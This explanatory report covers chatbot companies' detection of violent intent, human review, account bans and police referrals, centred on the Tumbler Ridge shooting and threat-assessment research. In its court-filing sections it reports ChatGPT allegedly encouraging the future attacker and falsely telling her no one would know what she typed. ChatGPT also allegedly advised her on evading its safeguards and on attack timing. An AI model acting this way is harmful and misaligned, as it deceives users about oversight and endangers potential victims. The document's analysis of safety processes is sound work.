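# Detecting Violent Intent in Conversations with AI Systems: Methods, Thresholds and Reports to the Police

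## How a conversation with a chatbot can reach the police

Companies that run AI chatbots search their users' conversations for signs that someone may hurt another person. Software flags suspect conversations, staff read some of them, and the staff can close an account or report its owner to the police. A report that the company makes on its own initiative is called a referral. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman whom Anthropic reported after she told its chatbot, Claude, about her violent ideas. She faces a felony charge.

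OpenAI first disclosed the practice on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post mostly about suicide and emotional crises. According to one paragraph, when OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts and may tell the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, pointed out that the company had buried this in the middle of a long post, and described readers as incensed. The German technology site heise online reported in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it had asked OpenAI whether the company scans every conversation, including those of paying subscribers, and had not yet received an answer. It also wondered whether OpenAI would report a case to the police where the user lives or where the company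 has its headquarters.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Our commitment to community safety*, on 28 April 2026. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the site of a 2026 shooting, for not alerting police to a user account that OpenAI had banned.

Social networks also look for threats, but friends, strangers and sometimes the target can usually see a threat posted there and report it. OpenAI accepts reports from users too, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, but in a private chat nobody else is present to make one. People also write differently when they are alone. A novelist may spend a month on a fictional murder, and a man may type out a violent fantasy about his former wife that he would never tell a friend and will never act on. The exchange can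 run for weeks, so an alarming line may be far from the lines that explain it. Much of the text also comes from the company's own chatbot, which may have kept a story going or fed a grievance.

### Self-harm, abuse images and police requests

OpenAI treats a user who threatens suicide differently from one who threatens someone else. ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that, in the case of one woman who later died, a human therapist would have had a duty to report the danger. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 1.2 million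 people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, so reporting them all would give the police more than a million names a week.

Teenagers are a partial exception. OpenAI explained in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that it may notify parents when its software and reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm, and it left open the possibility of contacting emergency responders. A conversation can also fall under the rules for both self-harm and violence against others. If a user writes that he will kill his former partner and then himself, the threat to the partner makes it a case of possible violence against others.

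Child sexual abuse images take another route. Both companies report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. According to OpenAI's child-safety figures, a report may contain the image itself and information about the user and the child, and several reports may concern the same person. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 15,079 for the same months, 12,614 of them from hash-matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A match means that someone has already judged the file to be illegal. No comparable list exists for violent intent, which concerns something that has not happened yet.

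Police can also ask a company for data. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations, but a subpoena or court order can be enough for other account data. The company notifies the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency, make notice dangerous. It can also disclose data without a warrant to prevent death or serious injury, and it disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025.

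With a referral, the company picks out the user and decides what to send before any officer or judge has asked for it. Far less is known about these cases. OpenAI's transparency page lists 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, but gives no count of violence referrals. The figure of 200 came from a blog post of 30 October 2026. Rijo found no breakdown in the post by country, type of threat or outcome, and no earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027 but hasn't said which figures it will contain.

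### One conversation, stage by stage

This example uses an invented user and follows the stages that OpenAI has described for ChatGPT. Martin loses his job at a warehouse on an industrial estate and blames his supervisor. Over three weeks he keeps returning to one conversation with ChatGPT. He asks for help with a letter of complaint, and then for advice about sleeping badly. He has ChatGPT write a short story in which a dismissed worker waits for his old boss in a car park. A few nights later he writes that he knows when the supervisor's shift ends and that the man "won't see it coming". He also asks how quickly the police usually reach the industrial estate.

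**The model's reply.** ChatGPT responds before any employee is involved, and it has little information beyond what Martin has typed. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, but to answer neutral questions about violence. The model therefore has to distinguish the short story from the question about the police. OpenAI acknowledges that one message can look harmless while the pattern across a long conversation is worrying, and reports that it has improved ChatGPT's recognition of such patterns.

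OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. In its example, the model first gives a suicidal user a hotline number but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. After three weeks of sympathetic talk, ChatGPT might answer Martin's question as though it were part of the story. OpenAI has since announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A refusal denies Martin the information, but other software determines whether anyone at OpenAI learns about him.

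A flag is an automated mark on a conversation or account that may break the rules or show danger. OpenAI's flagging tools include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), blocklists and hash-matching. The tools analyse an account's behaviour as well as its text. Hash-matching would not flag Martin's conversation, because he has uploaded nothing.

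Automated systems might wrongly flag the car-park story, which thousands of harmless people could have asked for, or miss the later message because it mentions no weapon. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

**Human review.** Trained staff, working in secure systems with limited access to user information, then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern of behaviour over time. Martin's reviewer can therefore find the complaint letter and the short story, which software may have scored separately or ignored. The reviewer has to judge Martin from what he typed, some of it late at night and some of it fiction, and cannot tell from this whether he owns a gun, has a police record or has already followed his supervisor home.

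**Dismissal or ban.** The reviewer may decide that Martin is venting and dismiss the flag. If he then attacks the supervisor, his conversation will have been a missed warning, meaning a sign of coming violence that led to no protective action. The reviewer may instead decide that he broke the rules. OpenAI then aims to disable his account immediately, ban any others he has and stop him from opening new ones. If Martin were a teenager with a linked parental account, his parents would also receive an alert. Constantin dates this measure to July 2026.

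Martin can appeal the ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for violence, but they do show that many accounts are wrongly banned. Even if Martin's ban is correct, the company can no longer see his conversations, while he still has his grievance and still knows the supervisor's shifts.

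**Escalation.** If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to more senior or more expert staff. OpenAI escalates only a small subset of cases. These investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The investigators have more time and training than the first reviewer and may have more context, but they still know Martin mainly from his use of ChatGPT. Escalation can also cause delay, which matters because Martin knows when the next shift ends.

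**Referral.** The investigators now compare the case with the referral threshold, the standard a case must meet before the company contacts the police. Under OpenAI's current wording, the case must involve an imminent and credible risk to others, but the user need not have specified a target, a method and a time. If Martin's case meets the threshold, OpenAI has to decide whom to tell and what to send. In two cases from 2026, the information went to the FBI, which passed it to a county sheriff in Florida and to the Ministry of Justice in Brazil.

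The police apparently received incomplete records in those cases. A Florida officer found only the user's messages in the file, without ChatGPT's replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that relays *USA Today*. Rijo reports that the Brazilian suspect's lawyer complains of the same omission. Such a file would include Martin's request for a story but not the story itself, so an officer would have a harder time seeing which of his later remarks continued it.

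**Police action.** Unlike the company, officers can visit Martin, speak to the supervisor, and check for weapons and earlier complaints. In the Florida case, a 25-year-old man had moved from discussing a break-up to threats of rape and murder. Deputies visited his former girlfriend and learned that she had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) states that the referral "plausibly prevented harm". A stronger claim would be hard to support because there is no way to confirm that an attack would otherwise have taken place.

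The Brazilian case is less settled. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt. In Florida, the woman's screenshots supported what the man had told ChatGPT. When the chat is the main evidence, it is a much more serious problem that the chatbot's replies are missing.

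### Measuring the errors

A false positive is a person or conversation that the system marks as dangerous and that is not. A false negative is a dangerous one that the system fails to mark. Suppose that software checks 10,000 conversations, ten of which come from people who truly intend violence. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
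| Truly dangerous | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 92 (false positives) | 9,898 | 9,990 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations examined that are truly dangerous, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of truly dangerous conversations that the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly dangerous, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. The software in this example classifies 99% of all conversations correctly, but 92 of the 100 it flags are not dangerous.

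The harm from a false positive depends on how far the case proceeds. A mistaken flag lets a stranger read a private conversation, a mistaken ban takes away someone's account, and a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to their door. Human review is meant to remove harmless cases before a ban or referral. If reviewers dismiss 85 of the 92 harmless conversations and keep all eight dangerous ones, 15 cases remain and precision rises to 53%. Recall cannot rise, because the reviewers never see the two dangerous conversations that the software missed. If they also mistake one of the eight for fiction and dismiss it, recall drops to 70%.

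## The Tumbler Ridge case

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to her former secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account. Staff read her conversations and argued over whether to call the police. The company closed the account for breaking its rules but did not contact the police.

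### The flag and the dispute over calling the police

By the spring of 2025 Van Rootselaar was telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes one exchange from a complaint that victims' families filed against OpenAI. Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass attack, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that dark thoughts without any intention to act are more common than people realise. She objected, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." That message could come from someone who will never hurt anybody or from someone in the early stages of planning an attack.

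In June OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). Over several days she had described scenarios involving shootings. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case fell short of OpenAI's threshold at the time, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and the company banned the account (Mother Jones, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and OpenAI later confirmed it.

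It is harder to establish who at OpenAI wanted to report the account to the police. The Canadian Press (2026), summarising the Journal's story, wrote that employees had concerns and considered alerting the authorities. But one lawsuit alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that Sam Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety team. OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning in what they could see at the time.

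If the staff were simply divided, the company made a difficult judgement under its own standard that turned out terribly. If the people who had read the chats asked twice for a referral, the executives who refused bear much more of the responsibility. Internal messages from June 2025 would probably show which account is closer to the truth, if the lawsuits get far enough for them to be disclosed.

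Van Rootselaar was 17 when the software flagged her. OpenAI did not yet send alerts to the parents of teenagers with linked accounts, so it had no routine way to warn her mother, who lived with her and held a firearms licence.

### The second account and the attack

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account from the same device, according to the court documents that NPR describes. OpenAI's system for recognising people who return after a ban missed her. The families allege that ChatGPT congratulated her on getting back in. It also allegedly told her that, since nobody had contacted her, the ban was almost certainly routine enforcement of the terms of service and the police were not involved, which was true of the police.

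The families count more than 100 questions to ChatGPT about weapons and explosives between June 2025 and February 2026, and they allege that it treated these as routine.

She also left signs elsewhere. On Roblox, a platform where users build their own games, she made a simulation of a mall shooting. She joined a violent-video forum that other mass shooters had visited. In October 2026, prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, an American, with conspiracy to murder. They allege that she met Bryant online and, from November 2025, discussed her preparations in their private messages. They also allege that on 6 January she asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and that Bryant promised to tell no one. Bryant allegedly tried to talk her out of the attack but never contacted the police.

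Van Rootselaar was still consulting ChatGPT on 10 February. The families allege that it advised her on timing less than three hours before she began shooting at the school.

### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices Tumbler Ridge. The Journal published its report about ten days later. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a notice on the website of MCAC, a Maryland state agency, quotes an email in which OpenAI said it had considered alerting Canadian authorities.

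Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent them a letter with its version of events. She confirmed the flag, the human review and the ban. She also disclosed that OpenAI had found the second account only after the killer's name became public, and had then given it to the police. She wrote that under its loosened referral criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are to possible violence.

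In April, Altman apologized to the town in a letter, writing that he was "deeply sorry", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). By then the province's chief coroner had ordered an inquest. According to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), it will examine AI's role, whether state systems failed, how the killer got her weapons, and what mental health care is available in remote areas.

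Families began suing OpenAI in April, and more than thirty complaints accusing it of negligence are now before a federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases in September. According to NPR, OpenAI filed a further motion in December that relied on its users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI called the attack an unspeakable tragedy and said that it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

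### The fight over the chat logs

When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The journalist Mark Follman described some of them in Mother Jones that month and again in November, the second time drawing on several unnamed sources. Owen (2026) summarises both articles in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*. In Follman's account, ChatGPT described a classroom shooting in vivid terms, advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, and praised a gun accessory she had made before helping her with a technical problem.

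OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley denied almost all of the request. A party that wants to seal records in an American court has to give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in access, and Corley found that OpenAI had not done so. She considered a blanket request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material.

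OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. But the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more since the motions were filed. OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, but had not shown that it covers ChatGPT. The user in this case was dead, and a court might well give more weight to privacy if a living suspect objected.

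At the plaintiffs' request, Corley did allow the parties to withhold passages containing tactical advice or guidance on making weapons. She refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT answered a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems is a central issue in the lawsuits.

On 8 December, the court released the complaints with most redactions removed. In one exchange that Johnson quotes, Van Rootselaar asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall in Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously and added, "I'm not calling the cops." When she pointed out that a bot could not call anyone, it agreed that she could tell it anything and no one would know. That was false, because OpenAI scans conversations and its staff can read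 them.

The plaintiffs chose these excerpts from a very long record to support their case, and the surrounding conversation may make some of them look better or worse. Employees read conversations from the first account in June 2025, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read the second account before the attack. Much of the most alarming material dates from after June, including most of the weapons questions and a conversation, six months before the shooting, about how people online would see her afterwards. OpenAI is responsible for what its product said in these later exchanges and for failing to notice them, but the staff who debated the case in June could not have known about them.

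### Where the process failed

OpenAI's software worked in June 2025, when it picked out one account from a service with hundreds of millions of users and passed it to people who recognised that it was serious. It did much worse with the second account. The families allege that nothing in that account led to a flag for the police, and O'Leary mentions no flag in her letter, only that the account was discovered after the killer's name was public. Her promise to review the automated systems' settings suggests that OpenAI also has doubts about them.

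The human reviewers also saw the danger, and some of them wanted to call the police or at least considered it. But leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for referral. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk was credible in June 2025, when the evidence was several days of violent scenarios. Imminence is easier to judge in hindsight. The attack was eight months away, and if the prosecutors' account of the messages with Bryant is right, Van Rootselaar was still deciding in January whether to attack a mall or her old school. The leaders were therefore right that the risk was not imminent, in the ordinary sense of the word.

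That makes the threshold the weak point. Under it, OpenAI could ban users who broke the rules and call the police about those who were about to attack, but it had no response for a teenager who might become dangerous over the following year. By the time the danger was imminent in the plain sense, less than three hours remained before the shooting at the school. In that time, OpenAI would have had to flag, review, escalate and refer the case, leaving officers enough time to reach her.

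O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today is hard to evaluate, because she gave it knowing about the attack. In her letter, she dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, which would mean that it began before the attack. Nothing in the letter suggests that the company then reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence. If it had applied the looser standard to them, the June account might have reached the police while Van Rootselaar was still alive.

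The ban showed her that OpenAI had noticed her, and when no police officer came, she could infer that the company had probably not reported her. It also meant that a reviewer who opened her second account would have seen questions about weapons but not the shooting scenarios from June that made them alarming, unless the system had connected the two accounts. If it had, the return of a user banned for violence would have been a good reason to look again.

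ChatGPT's answers may have made matters worse before any employee became involved. If the quoted exchanges are representative, it often encouraged a user it should have refused or tried to calm. The families also allege that the chatbot wrote scenes closely resembling the eventual attack. This claim deserves more caution because the user also discussed attacks on a university dormitory, a mall and a Calgary high-rise, and when someone imagines that many shootings, one of them is likely to resemble whatever happens later.

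### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

Police had gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, and doctors had admitted her to hospital more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. The last police visit, in the spring of 2025, concerned self-harm, among other things. Earlier, within the previous two years, officers had seized firearms from the home. The lawful owner successfully applied to have them returned.

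The families argue that officers who knew this history might have recognised that a referral from OpenAI called for intervention. That is plausible, because each side held information that the other lacked. OpenAI's reviewers had read about shootings but had no way of knowing that the police had once removed guns from the writer's home. The police knew about the guns and the self-harm, but they did not know that the teenager had spent days describing gun attacks on other people, which presents a different risk from self-harm.

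A referral might have mattered most in the decision to return the guns. A relative told the Globe and Mail that the police had returned them about a month before the shooting. If so, a report from June 2025 would have been on file for half a year when the authorities considered the owner's application, and would have given them a reason to refuse it.

Refusing to return seized guns might not have prevented the attack. In February the RCMP stated that its officers had never seized the main gun used at the school or the shotgun found at the house. If so, the attacker could have carried out the attack with weapons that the police had never held. However, a court filing that came to light in November alleges that the police returned a gun she later used in the attack, in which case a referral could have kept that gun from her. The inquest may resolve this, since the coroner has included the source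 of the weapons in its scope.

There are also reasons to doubt that a report in June would have changed much. Repeated police visits, hospital admissions and a seizure of firearms had not kept her away from guns, and one more piece of information might not have done so either. An officer who visited that month would have met a 17-year-old who had written about shootings and could say it was fiction. According to prosecutors, her messages with Bryant about preparing the attack began only in November. The report would also have had to get from OpenAI in San Francisco to the officers who knew the family, and the company did not promise direct contacts with Canadian police until the following February.

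A referral to the police in the winter would probably have been far more useful than one in June. By winter, if the allegations are accurate, the second account contained months of questions about weapons, and Bryant knew that the user was considering her old school. A call from Bryant in January could have given the police a named person and a likely target, which is more than OpenAI's reviewers had in June. OpenAI could also have sent a much stronger report that winter, but only if it had noticed that the user it had banned was back.

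## What counts as a sign of violent intent

Some of the OpenAI employees who read the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 took its shooting scenarios as a sign of real violence to come, according to reporting quoted in Riedman's newsletter on risk and school security. Psychologists and police officers have been making this kind of judgement for decades through threat assessment, a structured method for judging whether a person is moving towards violence and for managing the risk.

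The method grew out of the US Secret Service's work on attacks against public figures. It starts from the difference between making a threat, which means uttering it, and posing one, which means heading towards an attack. Fein and Vossekuil (1995) wrote that many people who make threats never pose one, and that some people head towards an attack without ever making a threat. They advised investigators not to wait for a threat, because waiting draws attention away from better evidence. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) cites two studies covering 58 people who attacked public figures in the United States and Europe. None of the 58 had directly threatened the target or told the police beforehand.

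Martin, the dismissed warehouse worker in the earlier example, did not threaten his supervisor, who knew nothing about the chat. An assessor would want to know whether Martin had started to act on his anger.

### Fantasy, intent and preparation

Violent fantasies are common. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper about a questionnaire on violent thoughts, distinguishes such thoughts and daydreams from threats and plans. It cites an early study in which 68% of American undergraduates said they had had a homicidal thought at least once. According to *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (2025), people typically have violent fantasies in response to a threat or humiliation, and fantasies of unprovoked attacks are less common. A user who tells a chatbot that he keeps imagining his boss being hit by a bus has therefore given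 very little evidence of violent intent.

Intent means the person has decided to act, and preparation means they have begun to make the act possible. Far fewer people reach either stage than think about violence. In a survey of 5,726 Chinese adolescents, *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparation and 0.6% an attempt. Teenagers may boast or hide things on a questionnaire, so these figures may not be exact.

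Approval of violence is also a poor guide. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic, 2025) reports interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists, 30 of whom had used violence. Among those 30, 87% had supported violence, compared with 76% of those who had not used it. Bastiaens and her co-authors conclude that prevention should concentrate on what people do.

That advice is harder to follow with a chatbot because, unlike a diary, a chatbot can help its user plan, so some of what people do with it is preparation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

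### The eight warning behaviours

In 2012, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed eight "warning behaviours", patterns that may show that a person's risk of violence is rising. They drew the list from earlier research on attackers, conversations with colleagues and their own casework. The definitions below are shortened from theirs, and the chat examples are invented.

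| Warning behaviour | Definition | What it could look like in a chat | Innocent talk that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Asking when a particular mosque is fullest and where its exits are | A fire-safety officer asks the same |
| Fixation | A growing, angry preoccupation with a person or cause, usually with decline at work or among friends | Every conversation comes back to one judge, in harsher words each week | Someone is preparing an appeal, or getting over a divorce |
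| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause, or identifying with weapons or earlier attackers | Calling a past gunman a hero and signing messages with his name | A true-crime fan, an army recruit or a gamer talks about a hobby |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, often to test oneself | Describing an assault on a stranger "to see if I could" | A man ashamed of his first fight asks whether he needs a lawyer |
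| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target, usually shortly before an attack | A sudden run of questions about travel, errands and the target's week | Someone has a wedding to organise |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target | "I'm doing it on Friday, at my old school" | A joke, or a line from a song |
| Last resort | Desperation, with a belief that only violence is left and that it must come now | "There's no other way, and it has to be this week" | An exhausted person says he has no choice but to quit |
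| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | Asking for help with a message that tells a former wife she will die | A woman pastes in a threat she has received and asks what to do |

Some of these are easier to see in a conversation than others. Fixation should be fairly easy to see in a long chat history, and so should a change from fixation to identification. Guldimann and Meloy (2020) describe this change as a shift from what a person thinks about all the time to what the person becomes, and consider it a possible critical marker of mobilisation for violence (*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*). Novel aggression happens outside the conversation, so the company learns of it only if the user mentions it.

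Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, define energy burst by a person's offline activity and expect their visible online activity to fall at the same time. Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, posted less on the social network Gab in the week before the attack and nothing on the day before it. A chatbot company would have trouble telling such a user from one who had lost interest in the product.

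The warning sign called "last resort" is easy to confuse with ordinary misery. Mother Jones (2026) quotes the chat logs of the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who was lonely and suicidal in the months before the attack. "Women just hate me," he told ChatGPT. "IDK what to do about it." Plenty of unhappy young men could have typed the same words, which contain no deadline or mention of violence.

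### How well the signs separate attackers from others

In *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern*, Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014) compared court and police files on nine German school attackers with files on 31 students who had alarmed people but, in the authorities' view, had no serious intention of attacking. In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to survey 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had later committed or attempted violence.

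| Warning behaviour | School attackers | Students of concern | Threateners, later violent | Threateners, not violent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pathway | 9 of 9 | 2 of 31 | 91 of 133 (68%) | 23 of 124 (19%) |
| Fixation | 8 of 8 | 5 of 31 | 89 of 133 (67%) | 38 of 124 (31%) |
| Identification | 9 of 9 | 3 of 31 | 82 of 133 (62%) | 20 of 124 (16%) |
| Novel aggression | 5 of 9 | 1 of 31 | 83 of 133 (62%) | 19 of 124 (15%) |
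| Energy burst | 2 of 9 | 0 of 31 | 86 of 133 (65%) | 21 of 124 (17%) |
| Leakage | 9 of 9 | 28 of 31 | 81 of 133 (61%) | 17 of 124 (14%) |
| Last resort | 7 of 9 | 0 of 31 | 81 of 133 (61%) | 23 of 124 (19%) |
| Direct threat | 1 of 9 | 12 of 31 | 111 of 133 (83%) | 91 of 124 (73%) |

The German contrast looks almost too good, partly because of the study's design. Meloy and his co-authors excluded any student whom an expert had rated even mildly risky and any case where an intervention might have prevented an attack. This removed the ambiguous cases, where assessors most need help. The perfect score for pathway is also partly true by definition, because carrying out an attack counts as pathway behaviour.

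Survey participants answered one yes-or-no question about each sign, from memory, in the same sitting in which they reported their violence, and some may have described things they did after the violence. "Violence" ranged from pushing and shoving to homicide. When Almond and colleagues tested all eight signs together, pathway, energy burst and novel aggression were each associated with about three to four times the odds of violence. The other five signs did not significantly improve the model once it included those three.

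Leakage barely separated the German groups but clearly separated the survey groups, probably because the two studies selected people differently. Most of the German students came to the authorities' attention because they had leaked or threatened, so nearly all of them showed leakage. Everyone in the survey had made an explicit threat, which helps explain why direct threats were so common in both of its groups. AI companies face the same problem when software selects accounts for violent talk, because reviewers then cannot use violent talk to tell which of those accounts belong to dangerous people.

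Results from terrorism research are similar but less consistent. Meloy combined the eight signs with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a grievance or an ideology, in an instrument called the TRAP-18. Guldimann and Meloy review a study of 58 American anti-government extremists, 30 of them violent, in which pathway, identification, leakage and last resort were more common among the violent. Using the total from all 18 indicators classified 76% of the cases correctly, compared with 52% if everyone had been classified as violent. *Beyond binary* notes that energy burst and novel aggression were associated with less violence in that sample. But a comparison of 33 terrorist attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had managed successfully found that energy burst was more common among the attackers.

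Amman and colleagues regard pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort as the best-supported signs, but acknowledge the need for truly prospective studies, which would record the signs first and then see who attacks. Most existing research is retrospective and relies on files that include whatever investigators found after the attack. Meloy co-wrote much of this research, and he and Guldimann warn of bias when developers test their own instrument.

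Violent participants in the survey also reported more signs than the others, an average of 5.3 compared with 2.1, and Almond and her co-authors recommend treating a higher number as a higher risk. But MHS, which publishes the TRAP-18, tells assessors not to set a risk level by counting its indicators. Guldimann and Meloy advise active management, such as an interview with the person, when even one warning behaviour is present. A company that adopted their rule would act against many harmless people. In the survey, the rule would have covered at least 91 of the 124 participants who never became violent, because those 91 had made direct threats.

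### Is confiding in a chatbot leakage?

Most school attackers tell someone beforehand, so it matters whether telling a chatbot counts as telling someone. Mary Ellen O'Toole, then at the FBI, introduced the term "leakage" in 2000 for any clue to feelings, fantasies or intentions that might signal an impending attack, including clues in stories, poems and doodles. In 2011, Meloy and O'Toole narrowed the term to communicating an intent to harm a target to a third party. They wrote that third parties are "typically other people", but they also listed diaries as a means of leakage and counted as an example the diary in which Sirhan Sirhan wrote "RFK must die" for months before he shot Robert Kennedy.

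By that standard a chat could qualify, even though no person has heard it. German researchers use a broader term, "leaking", which also covers preparations and an interest in earlier attacks. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* (Rumpf, Horn and colleagues, 2024) counts behaviour as leaking only if third parties who might disapprove can observe it while there is still time to intervene. A ChatGPT conversation meets this condition because OpenAI scans it and OpenAI staff can read it. The same words typed into a model on the user's own computer would not, because nobody else can see them.

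It therefore seems reasonable to count a stated intent as leakage if the company can read it. The research on leakage is harder to apply to conversations with an AI system. Meloy and O'Toole suggest that people leak to frighten others, to get attention, to feel powerful or because they cannot contain their anxiety. Some of these motives make little sense for a user who believes that no human is reading. Privacy might make his words more honest than a boast to classmates, or it might mean that he is only trying out a fantasy without consequences. The published rates of leakage come mainly from remarks to friends, relatives and online audiences, so they are not enough to determine which is true.

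A friend can also do things that a reviewer cannot, such as ask the person a question or look in their garage. But friends and relatives often fail to recognize a threat. Matti Saari told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. In 2008 he killed ten people at his college in Finland. A trained reviewer might take such a remark more seriously, but would not know the person who made it.

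The several days of shooting scenarios in the Tumbler Ridge account were leakage under O'Toole's original wording, but under the narrower one they were leakage only if they expressed an intent to harm a target. The user had told ChatGPT that she thought about doing bad things but hadn't done them. Planning doesn't require an audience, so an assessor can treat it as pathway behaviour regardless of who the user thinks is reading. *Between 988 and 911*, a policy report presented by the Social Science Research Council, says that a chatbot may receive private signs of planning before anyone has made a public threat.

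### Rules about content and judgements about people

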